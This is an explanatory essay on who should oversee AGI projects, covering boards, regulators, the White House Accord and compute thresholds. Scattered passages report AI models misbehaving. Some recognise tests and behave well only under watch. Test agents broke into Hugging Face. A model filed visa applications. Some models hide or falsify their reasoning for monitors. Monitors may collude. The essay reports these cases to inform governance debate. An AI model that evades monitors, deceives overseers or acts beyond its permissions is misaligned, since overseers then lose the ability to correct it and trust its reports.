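# Governing AGI development: who should oversee it, what human oversight can achieve, and who should decide

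## What AGI projects are and who controls them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. An AGI project is a company, state programme or other organisation trying to build AGI. At the end of 2026, a handful of companies run the leading projects, and at least one of them leaves most of its programming to its own AI.

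Governing these projects means deciding which institutions should check them and which should be able to stop them. It also depends on whether people can oversee systems more capable than themselves. Inspectors have long supervised nuclear plants, airlines and banks while knowing less than the people they inspect, but an advanced AI system, unlike a reactor, may understand the inspection.

### Two definitions of AGI

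Lawmakers and companies sometimes want a rule that takes effect "when AGI arrives". Such a rule needs an agreed test for AGI, because the definitions in use conflict.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the cognitive range and skill of a well-educated adult as the standard. It scores systems on ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, memory and speed. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, scored a little over half overall but close to nothing on storing new long-term memories.

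A system could meet either definition without meeting the other. A model that keeps no lasting memories but does most paid work well with the help of written notes might satisfy OpenAI's charter and still fall short on the ten abilities. A model with a full score on all ten might be too expensive or too unreliable to outperform people at most paid work, much of which is physical. A law that required a licence "on reaching AGI" would apply from different dates under the two definitions, possibly years apart, and a company that disliked the licence would argue for the later date. Microsoft and OpenAI faced this problem because parts of their contract depended on AGI. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

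### Overseeing systems and overseeing projects

System oversight means that people, or tools they trust, check and correct what an AI system does. Examples include an engineer reading a model's code before it goes live and a monitoring program blocking a dangerous command. Project oversight means that an outside or independent body checks, and if necessary stops, what an AGI project does.

Overseeing an AGI project depends on being able to oversee the system it builds. Suppose an inspector with full legal power over a company must decide whether its new model may run experiments unattended. The inspector will look at test results, activity logs and reports from monitoring software. If the model can recognise a test and behave well until it ends, or if its work has become too complicated for anyone to follow, those records are of little use and the inspector has no good way of knowing when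 to refuse permission.

A body that bans all training above a certain size is an exception, because it needs to know only that the training is happening, which it can find out by counting chips and measuring electricity use. So people who doubt that anyone can oversee very capable systems have a reason to favour stopping development over inspecting it. System oversight can also work well inside a company that no outsider checks, but that company remains free to carry on after it learns of a danger.

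### The decisions an overseer might control

Developers commit chips, power and money to a training run before anyone knows what the finished model will be able to do. The start of a run appeals to regulators because the developer can state the run's size in advance. A compute threshold is a limit expressed as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. But it measures the computation that goes into training, and as algorithms improve, developers get the same ability out of fewer operations.

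Once the model exists, the developer has to decide whether to use it inside the company before releasing it, or instead of releasing it. Rules that apply at release don't cover this internal use. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who stresses that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than the public ones and run them with vastly more computing power than any customer has.

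Letting AI run research is a further step, and at its limit it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Ginns, Preston and Murray (2026), in *How to govern self-improving AI*, propose that human researchers sort the AI's planned actions into tiers of risk beforehand. Routine work would go ahead at full speed. Creating any successor, or changing the next model's training process or the tests used to evaluate it, would need a written case and human approval. A person would therefore have to approve each new generation, but how much that person can do depends on how fast the generations come and whether a human can follow the written case.

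A company can release a model by selling access, which the company can later withdraw, or by publishing the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. After it publishes the weights, the company cannot recall the copies.

Stopping can mean interrupting one task, ending a training run, withdrawing a model or closing a project, each much more disruptive than the one before. Overseers also need to be able to intervene early, because a model they can block only at release will already have been in internal use for months.

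### What an overseer needs

An overseer, whether a company board, a ministry or a panel of citizens, needs information, the competence to judge it, the authority to stop the work, independence from those it oversees, and accountability to someone else.

Developers hold most of the information about AGI projects. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes to publish how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. It also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Even developers can be late to notice when their own work speeds up. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In October the company warned that it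 might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. In November it added that this had already happened.

Giving overseers the competence they need is harder than giving them data. Anthropic warned in the same prospectus that parts of its work may become "difficult for any individual or group of humans to understand and control" as its AI model, Claude, takes over more of it. Overseers can use AI to read what people cannot, but they then need grounds for trusting that AI.

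An overseer needs the authority to order a stop and be obeyed; otherwise it can only comment. Its independence depends partly on who pays and hires it. Ginns and colleagues extend the idea of independence to software. A monitoring model from the same company as the model it watches may share that model's blind spots or collude with it, so they want a second monitor from a rival provider. An overseer must also be accountable, because a body that can halt the most valuable projects in the world is itself powerful, and someone has to be able to question and replace it.

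The requirements for good oversight conflict. The people with the most information and competence mostly work for the companies, used to, or hope to, which makes them less independent. Secrecy that keeps dangerous methods from rivals also prevents the public from judging the overseer. Ginns and colleagues add that safety rules in nuclear power, aviation and finance have always assumed that people can understand the work and keep up with its pace, and that someone is accountable for the result. They argue that recursive self-improvement undermines all three assumptions.

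### Who builds frontier AI, and how close self-improvement is

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable models. Meta and SpaceX also compete in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI are among the main developers in China. In the American companies, executives and boards make the decisions described above, within ordinary law and the voluntary commitments of the White House Accord of September 2026.

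Both measurements and opinions bear on how soon those decisions will concern self-improving AI. The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators first estimate how long a skilled person takes to do each of a set of mostly software tasks. They then have the AI attempt the tasks and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is *h*, the task length at which its chance of success is one half. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a skilled person would need, not the time the AI spends, which is usually much shorter.

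Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that AI time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete measured by how long they take people, are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The trend is more reliable than the individual horizons. LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis to include uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

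AI is also strongest at tasks with checkable answers. METR had models design new evaluations, and its researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November, researchers at Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that lead its capability index, on the organisation's own tasks, and none met the standard it sets for an employee (*Our latest work*). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have released on AI's work inside those companies. For matching models, at an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the comparison relies on a conversion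 from a general capability score, but the gap is consistent with METR's own warning that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. However, Naam had little data from Anthropic, the company with the most striking figures.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. By September the share was over 90%, according to Anthropic's October securities filing. Anthropic concedes that this measure overstates Claude's contribution, since it counts the quantity of code and ignores its quality. The company's research figures bear more directly on self-improvement. Anthropic sorted some 15,000 tasks from its internal records into categories and graded each category on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. The Chinese technology outlet IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that Claude led about 26%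 of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous. Claude also did the grading, so the 26% figure is not fully independent.

People's main remaining role is to choose the direction of the research. Anthropic tested how well models could do this by taking 129 moments when one of its researchers had made a wrong turn and asking models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had erred, the test is weak evidence about who has better judgement overall, but it is better evidence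 that the models are improving.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as voluntary. Zinner explains that a company can meet the threshold either with a model that could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost or by doubling the pace of progress, so that one year brings what two would have brought before. For the doubling to count, automation must plausibly account for much of it, and the trend must look likely to bring still more acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" this, and it relied on expectation, citing future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

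Both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other a trend. Unlike a threshold that depends on benchmark results, one that includes expectations can also give warning in advance. But Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders therefore know its conclusion but not the forecasts behind it, and the company also decides how to respond to that conclusion.

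Forecasts of what happens next vary widely. In Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's research figures, Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Naam thinks such projections badly overestimate what AI does in practice. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, expects full automation of AI research sooner than before, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the company's speed-up at about twofold. Davidson is less sure that a runaway acceleration would follow, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress. The wording of a question alone can shift forecasts by decades. When Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at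 every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could fully automate every occupation by 2116.

### Five views and four disputes

People who take these prospects seriously disagree about who should be in charge. Five views have serious support:

- Companies should stay in charge, under stronger boards and ordinary law.
- Regulators and independent auditors should stand over the companies.
- Governments should run a single AGI project.
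- The world should slow or stop development first.
- The public should decide, for instance through a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations or decisions.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a weaker judge can check a stronger system, how well today's human oversight of advanced AI works, whether one AGI project is safer than several, and whether states can agree on limits and verify compliance without relying on each other's word. Someone who is confident that a weaker judge can check a stronger system can focus on boards and auditors. Without that confidence, they will first consider stopping development, and must then believe that states can verify a halt.

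## Companies in charge under stronger boards and ordinary law

People who want companies to stay in charge of AGI would let each board decide when its company trains, uses and releases a model. Contract, property and liability law would apply to AGI projects as to any other business. Most supporters want stronger boards than a typical company has, and many accept some new safety rules. They oppose public ownership and are wary of any agency that would have to approve every step.

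### Why leave AGI with companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that no international body runs a frontier AI project and, as far as anyone publicly knows, neither does any government. A new public project would have to hire researchers, raise money and, if several states shared it, negotiate a treaty. AGI might arrive before all that was done, whereas work on the companies' own governance could begin at once.

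Companies also operate under laws that courts have long tested. Investors know roughly what they own, directors know what they owe to shareholders, and both know where to take a complaint when somebody breaks the rules. Bostrom thinks these arrangements may hold up better than a scheme invented for AGI, which would face its first serious test when the stakes were highest.

Speed is another advantage. An executive can halt a training run in an afternoon, while an agency may need a year to write a rule. Bostrom compares fast AI development to a military campaign, which commanders have to run by judgement because nobody can write the regulations in time. But he accepts that the faster events move, the more depends on the values and competence of a few individuals. He would therefore tie the company closely to the government, through regular meetings with a task force, officials who work inside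 the company or a standing oversight board, so the company would no longer govern itself in the usual sense.

Supporters also distrust regulators who answer to politicians, because an agency that can halt a project for safety reasons can also halt it for others. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a bogeyman of President Trump's movement. If Anthropic needed a licence from an agency under the president, the agency might refuse for reasons that had little to do with safety, and a court could take years to establish that. A larger fear is that AGI could automate policing, propaganda and military work, so a government that controlled it might no longer need its citizens' cooperation. Bostrom would rather have a company and a government that can each block the other.

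Executives can abuse power too, and voters cannot remove them. The case for leaving companies in charge therefore depends on either boards that can overrule management or a reason to think AGI will not give its owners so much power.

### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer such a reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to take decades to transform society, as those did. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned buildings and working methods around them, which took about forty years. Hospitals, banks and government offices will adopt AI only as fast as people can change their procedures, and they will adopt it most slowly where mistakes are most dangerous. This would give courts and existing regulators time to learn from early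 accidents.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, meaning that society should get better at absorbing harm from any AI model. The main alternative is nonproliferation, which would keep powerful models in a few trusted hands. They doubt that this could last, because the knowledge spreads, and they think it would meanwhile concentrate power and create single points of failure. In one of their examples, fraudulent email, a model that writes a persuasive message usually has no information about whether the sender is a marketer or a thief, so mail filters and browsers are better places for the defence. They still see a role for government, and they support incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

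Later in 2025 the two wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, who had forecast that AI would soon automate AI research. Both sides agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it came in the near future. They also agreed that alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, remains unsolved, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion, meaning runaway AI self-improvement inside a company.

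These concessions make the argument depend heavily on timing. Some recent evidence supports slow adoption, including Naam's finding that AI does far less real work inside companies than benchmark trends imply. But slow adoption mainly protects people from harm done by products. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that models no customer had yet adopted caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. AI companies are also the fastest adopters of their own technology, so the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor count on are shortest where the most capable systems are.

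### Open global investment

Bostrom, who doesn't assume that AGI will be a normal technology, proposes "open global investment", in which one or more companies build AGI, people and governments around the world buy shares in them, and the state where a company is based sets the safety rules. He thinks the present situation is already fairly close to this.

In Bostrom's example, a single American company, AGI Corp, sells three classes of share. All three pay the same kind of profit, but a Class A share carries one vote, a Class B share ten and a Class C share a thousand. Anyone in the world could buy Class A shares. The company could reserve the other two classes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares going to founders. Rival powers could invest too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Bostrom gives these numbers only as illustrations.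 He hopes that a Chinese official or investor who owns part of the leading project will have less reason to race against it or sabotage it, but he concedes that shares alone would not make America's rivals give up their own projects today.

Foreigners will invest only if they trust the United States not to seize the company once it becomes enormously valuable. The government would therefore promise not to nationalise it, impose special punitive taxes or force foreign shareholders to sell, and treaties could back the promise. The company could also keep some data centres and model weights abroad. Bostrom suggests a technical lock as well. Several countries would each hold a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the American data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. With twelve countries and a minimum of five messages, the data centres would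 stop only if at least eight countries withheld their messages.

The American government could still ban an unsafe product, vet technical staff, or shut down work on more advanced models until the company met its safety standards. Bostrom notes that the government already controls weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin without owning them, through security clearances, export rules, officials stationed at plants, and the Defense Production Act, which lets it require companies to fill its orders first.

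So in this model the host government could stop a project, and with the technical lock a coalition of foreign governments could too. But the protections against seizure also make a safety shutdown harder. Bostrom wants influential people to own shares so that they will resist expropriation, but a two-year halt for safety would also cost them money, giving them the same reason to resist it. Data centres abroad are harder for Washington to confiscate and also harder for it to switch off. Investors facing a long halt might not make the clear distinction Bostrom draws between seizure and a safety shutdown.

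### Would shareholders be more equal than citizens?

Bostrom also argues that the model is fairer to the world than an American state project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone holds the same amount and 1 when one person holds everything. The coefficient is calculated from a curve that plots the share of the total held by each bottom fraction of the world's population, ranked from the smallest holder to the largest. If *B* is the area under that curve, the coefficient is *G* = 1 − 2*B*.

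If the United States nationalised AGI and all its citizens owned equal parts, the 4.2% of the world's population who are American would own all of it. The Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% of people and then climb in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has area *B* = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2*B* = 0.958. Bostrom bases his figure for open investment on the world's existing distribution of stocks. Global wealth has a coefficient of about 0.89, and stocks are somewhat more concentrated, so he estimates 0.90 to 0.92. On these figures, open investment is less unequal than nationalisation.

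The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on the project being purely American. If a fraction *f* of humanity owns a project equally, the coefficient is 1 − *f*, so a public project reaches Bostrom's range once its owners make up 8% to 10% of the world's population. The United States and the European Union together have nearly 10%, so a project their citizens owned equally would have a coefficient of about 0.90, equal to his best figure for open investment.

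Votes change the comparison more. Suppose a handful of founders hold a share *s* of something and the rest of it follows a distribution with coefficient *G*₀. The founders are a negligible part of humanity, so the whole curve shrinks by the factor 1 − *s* until it reaches them, and the new coefficient is

*G* = 1 − (1 − *s*)(1 − *G*₀).

Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Putting in *s* = 0.501 and Bostrom's range for *G*₀ gives a coefficient of 0.95 to 0.96, about the same as nationalisation. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. With *s* = 0.1, the coefficient for profits is 0.91 to 0.93, which means they are spread more evenly than under nationalisation.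 Both calculations understate the inequality, because they assume that everyone else's shares are spread as widely as the world's stocks.

Even the voting figure understates the founders' control, since a bloc with 50.1% wins every vote in which it acts together. Under state control, power could be held by just as few people. Bostrom recalls that only a few leaders in Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. His measure works better for money than for power. He adds that taxes on AGI profits would spread the gains further, but acknowledges that most of the tax would by default go to the company's home country.

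### OpenAI's board and the 2023 dismissal

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later set up a profit-making arm under the nonprofit's board. The directors had a duty to the mission, not to investors, and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, its largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

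The directors lost because most of the company's value lay in employees who could leave, and many of those employees were about to sell shares at a high price. No court ruled that the directors had exceeded their powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* treats the episode as a warning that real power in an AI company may not match formal power.

But it was a poor test of whether a board can stop a dangerous project. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal and, according to OpenAI in March 2024, found that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety. The directors also told staff very little about their reasons. A board that could show employees evidence of a specific danger might keep more of them on its side.

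OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26% of the new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The foundation controls the company through its power to appoint and remove directors, not through that stake. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards and halt the release of a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained a commitment that directors would consider only the mission in safety and security decisions.

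Formally, the foundation can stop a release through its committee and almost anything else by replacing the board. But most of its directors also sat on the company's board when the new structure began, so they would often be overruling themselves. The agreement with the attorneys general may also change. One critic told Fortune (2026) that if the structure prevented a good price on the stock market, it would be no surprise if OpenAI asked to modify the agreement. Basu reports that Altman has since postponed the listing until OpenAI can "make confident safety decisions".

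### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gave a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the power to choose directors. Under the original design, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the trust would choose one of five directors at first and eventually three. The trustees would also get advance notice of certain major decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that trustees have no financial interest in the company, so that they can weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders.

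The trust now elects and removes a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's October prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The same filing introduced the founders' share, a single share with no right to profits, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their stake in Anthropic, which would not reduce this vote.

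According to Lichtenberg, if most of the founders cannot agree on a position, their share of the vote is split in the same proportions as the public shareholders' votes. The founders lose that share once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Until then, according to the filing, public shareholders generally cannot change the outcome of any vote.

Like Bostrom's model, Anthropic separates profits from votes, and it has put about 5% of its shares in a fund for public benefit. However, it does not meet his hope that both profits and votes would be widely spread.

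The trustees could stop a project only by replacing enough directors to form a new majority, which would then instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The founders may be able to prevent this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the structure as letting them overrule the trust if Anthropic's employees side with them. Employees have their own class of share, which carries votes on a few matters. This gives them a formal role in the structure, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat a board in 2023. Before the new share classes existed, Fortune reported that a large enough majority of investors could end the trust's arrangement.

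Four of the trust's five seats are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. They are experienced, and their reputations do not depend on Anthropic. But Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, and none of the four is known mainly for work on AI.

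Competition limits what even a determined board can do. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, although Amodei was among the chief executives who called for a slower pace in September. The company plans to use AI to improve AI and expects to lose to rivals if it doesn't. If the trustees ordered a halt, they would be accepting that loss, and other companies might immediately cancel out the benefit.

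### The White House Accord

A joint promise by all the leading companies could ease that problem. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (Elon Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met administration officials and agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

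| Layer | Its job | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Plan by 31 December 2026; minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Assess the controls independently | Hired by 31 December 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
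| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other layers and make sure that problems are fixed | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Banks and other listed companies use much the same layers to catch errors and fraud in their accounts. The layers let news of a problem reach directors without going through the executives responsible for it. That could have made a difference at OpenAI. Basu, citing a New York Times investigation, writes that executives there dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

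The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards are internal, so two companies could meet the same deadline with very different controls. An external auditor can report a failure to the board committee, which can press managers to fix it, but nobody outside the company gains the power to halt a training run. Auditors also may not see enough to find the failures.

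There is no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump also told reporters that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If that is true, it is a reason to leave the checking to the companies, but also to expect little from the outside auditors on whom the accord depends.

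A government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the promises. In October it told companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour by their models, after an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, calls the order a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies. Two days later the task force adopted its charter, which gives it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on three kinds of risk, including the control of models and accountability for them, according to Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

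Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and Amodei both defended the accord by calling it a start. Its text allows that laws or regulations may eventually follow. The deadlines give this defence some support, since within ten weeks the September promises had become tasks with set dates. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thinks the approach is wrong from the beginning. In remarks that Duball quotes, he argues that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between companies will reduce the danger. The president opposes new federal legislation and Congress is deadlocked, so a later law is some way off. The first audits will come sooner, and the accord's defenders will have a much better case if a company delays a model because of a bad audit.

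Ordinary law still applies in the meantime. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs rely on a California computer-crime statute and argue that the model's autonomy does not excuse the company that ran it. If they win, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its models during testing. The accord may also gain some legal force, because a listed company that falsely tells investors it is keeping such a promise can face a claim for misleading them. But liability is imposed only after the harm, and it deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns.

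### Staff who doubt their own models

Employees are best placed to warn a board, and in November 2026 some at Anthropic and OpenAI were alarmed. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the debates inside the two companies. They told her that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be released safely, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer understood how serious the risks are, and some feared that the companies would put profit ahead of safety.

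The sources are anonymous and described only as "many," and worried employees may be more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But the sources know far more about the unreleased models than outsiders do, and neither company's reply contradicted them. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it may hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more time for security. It also said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe."

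That reply bears on an idea being discussed at both companies, to stop releasing the strongest models and use them only internally. Mills notes that the companies could still sell products built with them. Keeping the models internal would reduce misuse by customers, but it would also shield the models from most of the outside pressure this approach relies on. Customers could not test them or take their business elsewhere, and an injured outsider might never learn which model caused the harm. The decision to stop would rest with the executives, the board, and any employees willing to resign over it.

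## Regulators and independent auditors over companies

Supporters of outside authority would let companies keep building AGI but take some of the decisions about danger away from them. A regulator would set legal duties, and auditors the company could not dismiss would check that it met them. In some proposals, an official could also stop a model's release or a training run.

### Why companies should not grade themselves

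A company that takes a dangerous step keeps much of the profit but bears only part of the possible harm, because a court can take no more than the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can release a model early, with a 1% chance of an accident that does $20 trillion of harm. The company's expected loss is $10 billion, so early release benefits shareholders if it earns more than that, even though the expected harm to everyone is $200 billion. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The threat of larger damages would not change its decision, because it could never pay them, but a regulator can step in before the accident.

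Companies don't capture all the benefits of their models either, since customers gain considerable value they don't pay for. A regulator who is blamed for accidents but never for delays may block models worth having. The argument shows that somebody should weigh the harm to outsiders, but not how strict they should be.

Companies also control what outsiders know about their AI systems. In *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, Anna August (2026), an AI auditor, describes finding that a university chatbot meant for questions about the academic calendar had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record of it because no rule required it. Outsiders know of it only because the university chose to commission an audit. At OpenAI, internal teams saw warning signs for weeks before anyone outside learned that the company's test agents had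 broken into Hugging Face. Anna August wants companies to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and give independent auditors access to their testing environments, none of which would require them to slow down.

A company's honest assessment of its own risks can still rest on weak evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey on the use of its models, but METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarseness of the questions. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

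### What three governments require

California, the European Union and the US federal government all have arrangements for overseeing the most capable models. They differ most in whether anyone can stop a company.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; the main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models that the director of the National Security Agency designates, using tests that may be classified |
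| What companies disclose | To the public: a safety framework and a report on each new model. To the state: serious incidents, within 15 days | To the EU's AI Office: technical documentation, including test results, and serious incidents | To the government: the model itself, for up to 30 days before release |
| Internal use | Covered, through regular risk summaries sent to the state | Partly covered; the duties depend on supplying the model in the EU | Not covered in general, though staff access may be limited during a review |
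| Who can order a halt | Nobody | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | Nobody, under the order itself |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that under the act, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the claims. The act is meant to produce evidence for later laws, and New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. A large developer's safety framework must address the risk that a model evades control while the company is using it internally. The developer also sends California's emergency services office a summary of its internal-use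 assessments, normally every three months, so the state should learn about models that may never be released to the public.

But the penalties are small. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. A developer also breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own framework, so it has a reason to promise little in it. Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 as a first step. They want California to build up its supply of evaluators, get fuller incident reports and prepare for recursive self-improvement.

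The EU has much stronger powers. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines, which for the same $50 billion company could reach $1.5 billion. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, do not apply until December 2027. The main gap is that the Act applies to models supplied in Europe, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own research might have few obligations to the Commission, although a voluntary code of practice asks developers to assess risks throughout a model's life. The Commission can take a model off the European market, but it has at most indirect power over a training run in Texas.

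Both laws decide which models to cover by how much computation was used to train them. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts this measure as a first screen. But a developer can keep its training just under the threshold, or use a small amount of further training to make a finished model far more capable. De Mooy would therefore add tests for dangerous abilities and checks on changes made after the main training run.

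Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, instead lets developers choose whether to give a model to a group of officials for security testing before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and De Mooy explains that an executive order cannot create such a requirement without a law behind it. In August the leading companies agreed to a review framework that the administration does not plan to publish. According to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026), the framework reportedly covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps secret. That excludes the Chinese open-weight models that most worry U.S. officials. The framework also reportedly limits how the developer's own staff can use a model under review. If so, it restricts internal use for up to 30 days, but companies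 submit models when they are nearly ready to launch, and staff may already have used them for months.

### How Washington acts without a statute

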